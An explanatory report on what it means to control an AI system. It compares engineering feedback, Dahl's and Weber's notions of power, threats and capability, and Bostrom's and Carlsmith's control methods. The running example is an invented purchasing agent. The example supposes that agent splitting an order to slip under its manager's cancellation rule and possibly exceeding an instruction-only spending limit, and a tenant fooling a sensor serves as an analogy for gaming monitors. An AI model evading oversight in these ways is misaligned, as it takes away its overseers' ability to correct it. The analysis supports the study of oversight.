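# What It Means to Control an AI System: Power, Threat and Capability Definitions Compared

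## What the question is and the terms it needs

Researchers, companies and legislators who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly say that people should keep it under control. "Control" has at least two ordinary uses. A driver controls a car, and a government controls a province. Both make something go the way they want, but by different means, and it is not obvious whether an AI system is more like the car or the province.

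A driver controls a car by turning the steering wheel and correcting the car's course when she sees it drift. Ice or a worn tyre can make the steering fail, but the car cannot refuse, so her control doesn't depend on its agreement. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) requires that drivers be able to "control their vehicles or guide their animals". The change of verb is apt, because a horse can resist its driver.

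A government that taxes a province collects the money only if several hundred thousand people pay and officials enforce the tax. Any of them could refuse, so the government has to give them reasons to obey, such as a penalty or a belief that the tax is fair. If enough people stop obeying, the government no longer controls the province, even though it still has its offices and police cars there.

Direct and less direct control can produce the same result. In *A new control problem*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) compares a person who steers a car with a passenger who tells a chauffeur where to go. The car turns right either way, but the passenger's control is less direct. It also depends on the chauffeur being both willing and able to follow instructions, while a driver only needs a car that is able to respond.

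People control AI systems partly as they control a machine and partly as they direct a person. A language model is a very large set of numbers that its developer can overwrite, yet people operate it mainly by telling it in plain words what they want, as they would a chauffeur. People who discuss AI control in public seldom say which kind they mean. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement, published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), asks for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", but it does not define "controllably". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even researchers who write at length about losing control do not first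 establish what control is. Definitions of the loss therefore differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, while other definitions also require a catastrophe.

### A schema for claims about control

A claim about control is easier to check when it takes the form "A controls B with respect to some outcome, over some range of circumstances, by some means." This form derives from *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which the political scientist Robert Dahl wanted every claim about power to state the power's base, means, amount and scope.

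A definition of control has to include the outcome being controlled, because control is nearly always partial. A driver controls the direction of her car but not the traffic around it, and a government may control what the people of a province pay in tax without controlling the language they speak at home.

The range of circumstances in which control holds is easier to forget. Nyholm describes control as more or less robust: a skilled driver can control a car in bad weather and when tired, while a poor driver can do so only in easy conditions. Since the two drivers look the same in easy conditions, a good record there is little evidence of control in harder ones.

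The controller must also make a difference to the outcome, and not by luck. Chin and colleagues include both conditions in their definition. Someone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want but does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. A lottery winner does not control the draw, because they won by luck.

A need not be one person. Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether the thing follows one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. These may be divided among several people. A bus driver steers, a mechanic understands the brakes, and the company can take the bus off the road. "Meaningful human control", another notion used for AI, also allows for several people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions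 for it: the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant people's reasons, and at least one person in the chain of design and operation must understand what the system can do and be in a position to answer for it. The second condition makes moral responsibility part of control, which the plain schema does not.

Chin and colleagues would reject the schema itself. They argue that speaking of a controller (A) and a thing under control (B) hides the setting of goals and assumes a lopsided relation that may not exist. They define control instead as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer controls his fields and has a great harvest, but he stays hungry because he cannot cook. Similarly, people could lose control of their courts to a flood of AI-generated fake evidence without any AI system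 gaining control of anything. This is a fair point about what matters in the end. The schema can cover part of it by treating the courts as B, but it cannot describe people losing the ability to form goals at all. Still, whether people can run their own affairs is a different question from whether anyone controls a particular AI system, and the second question requires an A and a B.

Much of the older disagreement about controlling technology is over who A is and what B is. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, describes four competing ideas that each identify A and B differently.

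For Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in animals and machines), A is the designer and B is a machine that adapts. A program can learn to beat the person who wrote it at a game if the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them, and the program can adjust its play to score higher. It needs nothing like a human mind. Wiener worried more about careless orders than about disobedience. He pointed to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and then cannot make it stop. Every generation of engineers since has concluded that the remedy is to specify more carefully what the machine should do and to predict better what it will do.

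From the late 1960s, critics asked who the designer was and whose interests the design served. In their version, A is everyone the technology affects. Elkus retells the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop who can't afford security software and has no time to learn the free alternatives. Strangers end up recording her through the laptop's camera and microphone. The people who built computer security had military and corporate clients in mind, not her, and she was harmed without any machine escaping its designer. These critics want affected people to have a voice in design, which is harder to arrange than a better specification because those people want different things.

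Alan Turing and his collaborator I. J. Good put humankind in A's place and a machine more capable than its makers in B's. Elkus, who says he is not neutral, thinks their later followers have framed the problem so that no safeguard could ever be good enough, because they assume an adversary that foresees every move and can escape any container. This is a reasonable criticism of how some people framed the problem, but it isn't evidence about how present systems behave, because Elkus wrote before companies deployed language-model agents.

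According to Elkus, the bleakest idea comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology*. Here B is the whole apparatus on which a society depends, and people lose control of it by adapting to it, even though it neither refuses orders nor wants anything. For example, users work around a program's bugs for so long that they forget they are bugs. Armies buy information technology to decentralise, but then generals cannot resist commanding corporals by video link.

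### Whether each side has to be an agent

Winner's case separates two questions that people often confuse, whether the controller has to be an agent and whether the controlled side does. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects and would act differently if those effects changed.

In everyday speech, both agents and non-agents can control things and be controlled. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by feedback, measuring the temperature and correcting it, and neither the thermostat nor the room is an agent. A driver is an agent, but the car she controls is not. When a government controls its taxpayers, both are agents. A car park barrier, which is not an agent, has some control over when drivers leave. Everyday usage doesn't settle what a careful definition should allow. Dahl stipulates that power exists only among people. Chin and colleagues require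 a controller to have goals of its own, so on their definition the thermostat is equipment and its owner is the controller. They also count companies as controllers, along with AI systems that behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way, even if no one has shown that those systems are conscious.

"Agent" also has a wider sense. In Nyholm's summary, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts in pursuit of goals. This includes simple reactive agents, which respond to set stimuli in predetermined ways. A thermostat arguably qualifies under this definition but not under the narrower one, because it does not compare what would happen if it switched the heating on with what would happen if it didn't. The narrower sense is the useful one for control, because a threat or a promise works only on something that takes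 expected effects into account. Even in the narrower sense, whether a system counts as an agent may vary from one occasion to the next. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, points out that a language model may be capable of planning while no plan drives what it actually writes.

### Four ways of acting on a system

The remaining slot in the schema is the means. A controller can move a system directly, remove some of its options, change its incentives, or change its motives.

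One of Carlsmith's examples shows the difference. An employee is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of succeeding. Success would bring her about $10 million and a life on the run under another name, and failure might bring the police. Whether she tries depends on how satisfied she is with her current job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The company could try to prevent the theft in several ways. Guards could walk her out of the building, which moves her directly. The company could cancel her access to the payment system, which removes the option. It could raise her salary or make detection more likely, which changes what she would get from each choice but not what she wants. Or it could try to change what she wants, so that she would find the theft repugnant.

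Choosing a means of control assumes something about whoever or whatever is being controlled. Guards and cancelled passwords work on an employee whatever she thinks, just as a wheel clamp works on a car, but a pay rise works only because she compares her prospects.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "control problem". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, explains this as a new version of the old problem of getting an employee to carry out an employer's wishes, with a developer in place of the employer and an AI in place of the employee. Bostrom divided the solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The EA Forum's entry lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing minimises the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings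 so that it benefits from behaving well. Stunting limits its abilities, and tripwires are tests that shut it down when they detect danger. According to a summary of his argument at the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Bostrom thought that developers must put either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because constraining it afterwards may be impossible.

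Carlsmith divides control into motivation control and option control. Option control takes the AI's motives as fixed and changes what it can choose between. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) divides option control into two kinds. The first restricts "rogue" options, which are ways for the AI to seek power that nobody meant it to have. The second shapes the AI's incentives in other ways, for instance by making cooperation more rewarding.

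| Means | Bostrom's term | Carlsmith's term |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the system directly | No separate term; a tripwire that shuts the system down comes closest | No separate term |
| Removing options | Capability control (boxing, stunting) | Option control: restricting rogue options |
| Changing incentives | Capability control (incentive methods) | Option control: other incentive shaping |
| Changing motives | Motivation selection | Motivation control |

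Bostrom classes incentives as capability control, which is odd because a promised reward takes away none of the system's abilities. "Option control" is therefore a better label. Even within that category, limiting options and changing incentives overlap, because a measure that makes theft less likely to succeed both narrows the thief's options and makes theft less attractive. Changing motives is less like persuasion with AI than with people. A developer changes a model's motives by retraining it, which alters the numbers inside it, so the means that looks most political of the four also involves a good deal of engineering.

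Carlsmith thinks the debate focuses too much on two extremes: AI systems that people could trust with any amount of power, and defences that would hold however bad the system's motives were. Ordinary societies fall between these extremes, since they make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

### Four definitions and a system to try them on

Four definitions of control fill in the schema. Under the engineering definition, controlling a system means keeping a measured quantity near a chosen value by adjusting the system's inputs, usually with feedback. Under the power definition, A controls B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Under the threat definition, A controls B if A can credibly threaten to penalize disobedience so that obeying is B's better option. Under the capability definition, A controls something if A can reliably put it into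 whichever of its possible states A chooses, across circumstances.

The four definitions of what it means for A to control B have different strict requirements. The engineering definition requires an outcome that somebody can measure. The threat definition allows only one means, which is threats. The power definition allows any means but adds a comparison with what B would have done anyway. The capability definition also allows any means, but has demanding requirements for outcomes and circumstances. A driver on a dry road plausibly meets the engineering and capability definitions, but it makes no sense to ask whether she has threatened the car.

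"Capability" means the controller's ability in the capability definition, but the AI system's ability in Bostrom's "capability control", which aims to reduce it. Carlsmith uses Bostrom's phrase more narrowly. He traces an AI's options to its capabilities and its environment, and uses "capability control" only for control of the capabilities, such as making a model unlearn something dangerous. He counts better laboratory security as control of the environment. Reducing the system's ability does not necessarily increase the controller's. A device that limits a van to 50 kilometres an hour reduces what the van can do, but doesn't make its driver any better at steering it.

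This report uses an invented case to compare the definitions. A wholesaler of catering supplies uses a software agent for its routine buying. The agent is a language model with access to the firm's stock records, a mailbox and the ordering system. Each morning it reads the stock levels, works out what will run short, asks suppliers for prices and places orders. It has written instructions to keep the shelves full as cheaply as it can, and to spend no more than €2,000 on any one order and €30,000 in a month. The ordering system rejects any order that would exceed the monthly limit, but the limit on single orders is set only in the agent's instructions.

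The agent buys from another supplier when one raises its prices and orders earlier when a delivery is going to be late, so in this work it selects its actions for their expected effects. A purchasing manager reads the list of orders every Friday. She can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, rewrite the instructions, lower either limit, or revoke the agent's login to stop it ordering altogether. She did not build the model and cannot tell from its internal workings why it chose one supplier over another. The company that built it can retrain it but has never seen the wholesaler's orders.

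## Engineering control: steering a system by feedback

On the engineering definition, controlling an outcome takes more than causing it, because the controller must also adjust what it does in response to feedback. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it switches the heating off once the room is warm enough. Afternoon sun may heat the room to 28 degrees, but it doesn't control the temperature, because it would shine just as hard if the room were already too hot.

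Someone sets a target for a quantity, such as the temperature of a room. A sensor measures the quantity, and the controller compares the measurement with the target and acts to reduce the difference. This loop then repeats. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the first chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, defines control as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". Feedback means that two systems each influence the other. A heater changes the temperature of the room, and the temperature changes what the heater does. A heater on a timer has no feedback, because it runs at set times whether or not the room is cold.

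Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), described feedback as using the difference between the desired motion and the actual motion as a new input. One of his examples is the steam engine that moves a ship's rudder. When the helmsman turns the wheel, valves open and the engine pushes the tiller until its angle matches the wheel's and the valves close. If friction slows the tiller, the valves let in more steam on the side that pushes it the right way, so the rudder ends up roughly where the helmsman wanted it, whatever the load, and nobody has to calculate the friction in advance. Wiener and his colleagues took the name cybernetics from the Greek word for a steersman, which also gave English the word "governor" by way of Latin. A governor can be the part that regulates an engine's speed or the official who runs a province.

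### A room and a heater

Suppose the target for a room is 20 degrees, it is 10 degrees outdoors, and every hour the gap between the two temperatures shrinks by a tenth. Let x(t) be the room's deviation from the target after t hours, so that a negative number means the room is too cold. Without heating,

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 1.

A room that starts at the target goes to −1, then −1.9, then about −2.7. It settles where x = 0.9x − 1, which gives x = −10, the same temperature as the street.

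Now add a heater that reads the deviation every hour and supplies u = −0.4x degrees of warmth. The equation becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.4x(t) − 1 = 0.5x(t) − 1,

and the room goes to −1, −1.5 and −1.75 before settling at −2, or 18 degrees.

The room stays two degrees short of 20 because this heater responds only to the current error. At 18 degrees the room loses 0.8 of a degree an hour and the heater supplies exactly 0.8. If the room ever reached 20, the error would be zero and the heater would supply nothing, so the room would cool again. The usual fix, as FBSwiki explains, is to add a term that accumulates past errors. The heat then keeps rising for as long as the room is too cold, and the loop can settle only when the error is zero. Designers often add a third term based on where the error is heading. According to *Feedback control*, an overview from the engineers' professional body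 IEEE, more than 90 percent of process control loops in manufacturing and utilities use this three-term controller or a simpler form of it.

Even the crude feedback heater does well when the weather changes. A heater fixed at 1 degree an hour would hold the room at exactly 20 degrees as long as the temperature outdoors stayed at 10. If it fell to 0 outdoors, that room would sink to 10 degrees. The room with feedback would sink only from 18 to 16, and no one would have to predict the weather.

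Stronger correction helps up to a point. With u = −0.9x, the room settles only 1 degree below the target. With u = −2x, on a unit that can cool as well as heat, every correction overshoots, and the room swings between too hot and too cold, each swing a tenth larger than the last. Wiener called this "hunting" and said that a ship's steering gear can hunt until it breaks down completely, especially when the correction arrives late. He and his colleague Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people could have the same fault. Rosenblueth answered at once that they could, and pointed to patients with purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. These patients reach for a pencil, overshoot it and start to oscillate.

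### What the input can reach

In complicated systems, it can be hard to see what an input can affect. Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) gives a general test. It calls the physical object to be controlled, such as a car, an aeroplane or a chemical reactor, the plant. The plant's state is the smallest set of numbers from which one can predict its later behaviour, given its future inputs. A state is controllable if some input can bring the plant from that state to zero, the target, in a finite time. The plant is completely controllable if every state is controllable.

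Gilbert (1963) quotes an earlier definition of Kalman's, in which some input must be able to take the plant from any state to any other. A plant that falls to zero by itself, and that no input can take anywhere else, is controllable under the 1960 wording but not under this earlier one. Lecture notes from Purdue University show that, for plants that move in steps, the two definitions agree whenever the matrix A, introduced below, has an inverse, as it does in the example that follows.

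Write the plant as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Here x is a list of n numbers, A says how they change by themselves, and B says where the input enters. Starting from zero, the state after one step is Bu(0), and after two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1). The input can therefore move the state only along the directions B, AB, A²B and so on. Kalman's rank condition, in the form that Lehigh University's *State Space Control* gives it, is that the plant is controllable if and only if the matrix

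[B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has full rank, which means that its columns include n independent directions. The list can stop there because, as Kalman proved, once one direction in the sequence adds nothing new, none of the later ones will.

For two rooms that don't affect each other, we can measure each room's temperature as a deviation from where it would settle unheated, which removes the steady effect of the cold outdoors. Each hour the living room keeps 0.9 of its deviation and the conservatory keeps 0.5, so A = diag(0.9, 0.5), a matrix with those two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the heater serves only the living room, then B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.9, 0). These vectors point the same way, so the matrix with columns B and AB has rank 1, and the heater cannot affect the conservatory.

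If one dial heats both rooms equally, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.9, 0.5). These vectors are independent, so the rank is 2. The dial can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures because the conservatory loses heat faster than the living room. Suppose the owner wants the living room 1 degree warmer and the conservatory unchanged. She adds 2.5 degrees to both rooms. An hour later, 2.25 degrees of that remain in the living room and 1.25 in the conservatory. She then takes 1.25 degrees off both, which leaves the living room 1 degree warmer and the conservatory back where it started.

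A single dial would fail with two identical rooms. Kalman's paper includes a similar system, two identical components side by side, which no single input can control however the engineer connects it. The input can move a combination of the two but never the difference between them. The remedy, according to a handout from the University of Texas at Arlington, is to add inputs, which here would mean a second dial.

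The rank test also does not account for how strong the input is. Kalman noted that when the input has a maximum size, a controller can recover the parts of a plant that grow by themselves only from within a bounded region. For example, a reactor whose excess temperature grows by a tenth every minute passes the rank test even if its cooling system can remove at most 1 degree a minute. If the reactor is 9 degrees over the target, the next reading is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and the operators can bring it back. If it is 11 degrees over, the next reading is 12.1 − 1 = 11.1, and the temperature keeps climbing even with the cooling at full power.

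### Why a controllable system may not be under control

Controllability means that a suitable input exists. To control the system, someone also has to find out what state it is in, work out the right input and apply it in time. A parked car with the key in the ignition is as controllable without a driver as with one, but without a driver nobody is controlling it.

Kalman called a plant observable if measurements of its outputs over a finite time are enough to determine its state. A thermometer in the living room never gives any information about the conservatory. But if a single gauge shows the sum of the two rooms' deviations, and with the heating off it reads 3 now and 2.3 an hour later, only one pair of starting values fits, +2 in the living room and +1 in the conservatory. The gauge therefore makes both rooms observable. This calculation resembles the one for the dial because, as Kalman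 proved, exchanging inputs for outputs and reversing the direction of time turns a controllability problem into an observability problem.

A linear system can therefore have four kinds of parts, which Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* sorts by whether the input affects them and whether the output shows them. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), Kalman proved that experiments comparing inputs with outputs can identify only the part that the input affects and the output shows. He also found, to his surprise, that such experiments may not reveal whether the system is stable, because a hidden part can drift towards failure while every reading looks normal.

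When both properties hold, feedback can set how fast a system settles. FBSwiki's *State Feedback* gives the main result that, for any controllable linear system, some feedback rule produces whatever rates of decay the designer chooses. The owner of the two rooms could replace 0.9 and 0.5 with faster rates, but she still could not hold the rooms at any temperatures she liked. Once she has got the living room to +1 and the conservatory to 0, she cannot keep them there, because the living room needs 0.1 of a degree an hour, the conservatory needs nothing, and her dial gives both the same.

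A plant can be kept under control without being completely controllable. If the heater serves only the living room, the conservatory is uncontrollable, but its deviation halves every hour anyway, and feedback on the living room is enough to keep both rooms near their targets. IEEE's *Controllability* therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls controllability a necessary precondition for designing feedback controllers. A plant can also be controllable without being under control. Kalman's property requires access to every state, which makes it closer to the capability definition of control than to the engineering one.

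Control also depends on when corrections happen. Kalman showed that a plant someone can steer continuously may become uncontrollable if they correct it only at fixed intervals that match the plant's own oscillation. Corrections can also come too late. If the agent orders too many napkins on Monday and the supplier ships them on Tuesday, the wholesaler's purchasing manager learns of the mistake on Friday, too late to cancel.

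### How many responses a regulator needs

A controller that measures perfectly and acts at once may still have too few actions to choose from. W. Ross Ashby analysed this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game between D, the source of disturbances, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

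Suppose the weather warms a room by 1 to 9 degrees, and a cooling unit has three settings, which remove 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The table gives the room's final deviation from its target temperature, with the best setting in bold.

| Warming | Low (removes 2) | Medium (removes 5) | High (removes 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−1** | −4 | −7 |
| 2 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 3 | **+1** | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | +2 | **−1** | −4 |
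| 5 | +3 | **0** | −3 |
| 6 | +4 | **+1** | −2 |
| 7 | +5 | +2 | **−1** |
| 8 | +6 | +3 | **0** |
| 9 | +7 | +4 | **+1** |

The unit reduces nine disturbances to three outcomes, the fewest it can achieve. There are nine rows and three columns, so R must use at least one column for three or more rows. No column contains the same outcome twice, so those rows have at least three different outcomes. In general, R can't get the number of outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. To hold the room at exactly one temperature, the unit would need nine settings.

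The proof relies on Ashby's assumption that no column repeats an outcome, which he made to exclude games that are too easy for R. One of his exercises describes an easier game. A butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of the three guests with just two bottles, sherry for either man and gin for Mrs B. A tortoise's shell is an even easier case, because a single passive barrier protects against bites, blows and falls.

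Ashby's law also concerns the number of possible outcomes, regardless of whether they are bad. Ashby treats regulation as keeping the important variables within an acceptable set of values. For example, a room that stays within 1 degree of its target temperature is fine for most purposes. Both points matter when people apply the law outside engineering, as some do to argue that nobody could control a superintelligence.

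Ashby also had a practical way to compare regulators. Two water baths are tested for a day with similar disturbances, hot and cold objects placed in the water, while their temperatures are recorded. The better bath is the one whose record does not show when the objects went in. By this standard the heater with feedback is good but imperfect, since a fall of 10 degrees outdoors still causes a fall of 2 degrees indoors.

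### The plant need not be an agent

The engineering definition covers agents as well as things that don't make choices, such as the rooms, rudders and reactors discussed so far. An anaesthetist who adjusts a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure near a chosen value is using feedback on a person, though the patient's own choices play no part in the loop. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went further in a 1943 paper where, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, published by the Santa Fe Institute's press, they argued that one analysis of purposeful behaviour covers machines, animals and people's intentional actions. On that view, steering a car and governing a province would differ only in complexity.

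A better reason to keep them apart lies in the assumptions behind the mathematics. Kalman's 1963 paper sets out axioms for a dynamical system, modelled on Newton's mechanics. The present state and the inputs from now on determine every later state by a fixed function, and future inputs have no effect on the present. A room satisfies both conditions, so an engineer can measure how it behaves and then design a heater for it, confident that installing the heater won't change how the walls lose heat.

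### When the controlled side adapts to the controller

Suppose the plant contains something that models the controller and acts today on what it expects the controller to do tomorrow. The axioms still hold if we count those expectations as part of the state, but this doesn't help the engineer much. When she changes her control rule, the expectations change, and so does the behaviour she designed the rule for.

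Suppose a tenant lives in the heated room. The landlord's heater supplies −0.4x and holds the room at 18 degrees, but the tenant wants 22. He hangs a damp cloth over the sensor so that it reads 5 degrees low. The heater now supplies −0.4(x − 5), and the room settles at x = 2, which is 22 degrees, while the landlord's log shows 17. The walls and the heater behave as before, but the sensor's output, which used to depend only on the temperature, now also depends on what the tenant wants the heater to do.

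The landlord sees that the logged temperature is below the target and strengthens the correction to −0.9x, which would hold an empty room at 19. This helps the tenant, who now has to shift the reading by only 3.3 degrees to get the 22 he wants. If the landlord starts visiting on Mondays with his own thermometer, the tenant can take the cloth down on Sunday night. Each one's best move depends on what the other will do, so they are playing a game, and the landlord can't learn how to win it by measuring the room.

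The adaptation needn't be hostile. The purchasing agent might work out from past cancellations that the manager cancels any order above €1,500. Because its instructions are to keep the shelves full, it might then split a €1,900 order into two smaller ones. The manager based her rule on orders the agent placed before the rule existed, so the rule doesn't account for this change in behavior.

Wiener faced an adaptive target during the Second World War, when he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so gunners have to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener thought the chances of hitting a pilot who used his freedom like "a good poker player" would not be very good. But the pilot had rather little freedom, because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious and might break up the aircraft, the control surfaces took time to alter its path, and under fire he would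 probably fall back on his training. These limits made it worth trying to predict his path from the statistics of earlier flights. The method depends on them, since a pilot who knew how the predictor worked and had more room to manoeuvre could fly so as to mislead it.

### The engineers' reply and its limits

Engineers have tools for dealing with opponents, and Ashby's table illustrates the idea. Suppose someone who wants the room as far from its target as possible takes the place of the weather. If this opponent must move first, as the rules require, the regulator can answer each move and the deviation never exceeds 1 degree. The opponent's intent makes no difference here, because the table already covers the worst possible move. If the regulator has to choose first, with the same moves available, its safest setting is medium, and the opponent can then force a deviation of 4 degrees.

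Differential games extend this to continuous motion, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. The equation for the state has two inputs, one for each player, and the engineer looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the other player could do. Robust control provides a similar guarantee without modeling the opponent's goals. The engineer looks for a rule that works for every disturbance and model error within stated bounds.

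The heater already has a guarantee of this kind. Suppose the disturbance can take any value between −1 and 1 each hour, instead of staying at −1. With u = −0.4x, each hour halves the deviation and adds at most 1, so a room that starts within 2 degrees of its target always stays within 2 degrees. Even an opponent who knows the heater's rule and chooses every disturbance can't push that room further from its target than the constant cold did when it took the room to −2.

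But the guarantee covers only the disturbances that the model bounds. The tenant's cloth exceeded no limit on the disturbance, because the model had no term for tampering with the sensor. The engineer can add one. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 5 degrees, the same heater can keep the room within 6 degrees of its target, which is a weak but valid guarantee. She can add terms only for interference she has thought of, and an adaptive opponent has a reason to look for other kinds. Differential games require even more information, since the engineer must specify the equations of motion, the moves available to each player and usually the opponent's goal.

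Nobody has equations of that kind for a language model, whose possible outputs include almost any text, but engineers can still set bounds outside the model. The wholesaler's monthly cap is one such bound. As long as the ordering system works, the agent can't spend more than €30,000 a month through it, whatever the agent has learned about the manager. The limit on single orders is only an instruction, so the agent might exceed it. The monthly cap doesn't control what the agent buys, and a cap low enough to make every possible mistake harmless would leave the shelves half empty in December.

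## Political control: power over someone who could do otherwise

The wholesaler's limit on single orders works only if the agent obeys it, and governments likewise depend mostly on the obedience of people who could do otherwise. Sociologists and political scientists usually call this kind of control "power".

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever makes this possible. He thought this too broad for most purposes, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can enable someone to get their way. He added a narrower notion, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), which is the probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content. People may obey out of habit, affection or calculation,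 but Weber insisted on a minimum of voluntary submission, so a man whom guards carry out of a room has not obeyed an order to leave it.

Anyone who rules many people normally needs a staff, and the staff must have reasons to obey too. Weber thought that custom, affection and material interest, even together, do not make people obey reliably enough. Rulers therefore also try to convince people that their rule is legitimate, on the grounds that the law provides for it, that it is very old, or that the leader has exceptional gifts.

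### Dahl's measure

The power definition, which compares what B does with what B would otherwise have done, comes from Dahl. Suppose a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, and they do. He has no power over them, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who sends traffic down a side street does have power, because most of the drivers would otherwise have gone straight.

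Dahl measured the amount of power, M, by comparing two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act).

Say a minister wants a town council to lower its parking charges. The chance that it does so is 0.8 if she asks and 0.3 if she doesn't, so M = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In Dahl's example, his student Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change the chance, so polite requests give Dahl no power here. When he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98.

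M measures how much difference A makes, not how reliably A gets the result. A second minister whose request raises the chance from 0 to 0.5 has the same M as the first, although her council refuses half the time. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed. Dahl calls this negative power and admits that people don't ordinarily think of it as power. It is not control, because the father can't get what he wants.

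Weber's definition and Dahl's can give different answers. A guest who asks for the salt nearly always gets it, and wouldn't have got it without asking, so her power on Dahl's measure, M, is close to 1. But she could do nothing if her neighbour refused, which is the case Weber's definition concerns. An AI system that follows instructions willingly gives its user a lot of power in Dahl's sense. Showing that the user also has power in Weber's sense requires evidence about what happens when the system resists.

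Dahl found his own measure hard to apply. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. By that method, a senator who guesses which way the majority will go and votes with it looks very influential, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. Language models are easier to study in this respect because a tester can rerun the same task under different conditions, which is impossible with a Senate vote. The tester can run a purchasing task a thousand times with the €2,000 limit in the instructions and a thousand times without it, then subtract to find how much the limit changes the model's behavior.

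### Why a light switch passes the test

Dahl's formula also applies to a light switch. If a lamp comes on 99 times in a hundred when somebody presses the switch and never comes on otherwise, M is 0.99, slightly more than Dahl's power over Jones. Dahl adds that A must act before B responds and that the two must be connected, and the lamp meets both conditions.

By itself, the formula measures any sort of causal influence. It excludes lamps only because he stipulates that power exists among people, on the grounds that human relations are quite enough to study. He also avoids the question of whether power is the same as causation.

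The word "do" provides a better reason to exclude the lamp. *The Max Weber Dictionary* gives Weber's definition of action as behaviour that the actor invests with meaning. Jones's reading fits this definition because he knows what he is doing and why, but the lamp's lighting up does not. If "do" in the power definition means "act", B must be capable of acting, and pressing a switch gives nobody power over a lamp. If "do" covers anything that happens to B, the power definition also covers much of engineering. The purchasing agent is closer to Jones than to the lamp because it chooses suppliers for the effects it expects, but it is harder to say whether it invests its orders with meaning.

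### Power and force

By Weber's wording, someone who gets his way by shooting people has power. Bachrach and Baratz disagree in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They distinguish power from force by who makes the choice, and illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders three men to halt.

The first man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped even if this one had been unarmed, so the sentry has authority over him but not power. The second man runs at the gate and the sentry kills him. That is force, because the sentry protected the base without getting the man to comply. The third man wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. Bachrach and Baratz say the dead man had the power in this case, since he used the sentry's fear of dishonour and prison to get what he wanted.

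Power in their sense requires a conflict between A and B in which B gives way for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. This is close to the threat definition. Their definition also implies that a person who has to carry out a threat has partly failed. When President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in Korea, he was admitting that he couldn't make MacArthur comply.

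By this test, much of what people call AI control is force. If the ordering system rejects an order above the monthly cap, or the manager revokes the agent's login, the manager gets the result she wants without the agent complying. Force can be an advantage because it works even on a system that no threat would influence, but a working shutdown switch is not evidence that the system obeys.

A record of obedience can also mislead. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to like. Congress passes all of them, but this shows nothing about his power. The purchasing manager's record would improve in the same way if she learned which instructions the agent tends to ignore and stopped giving them.

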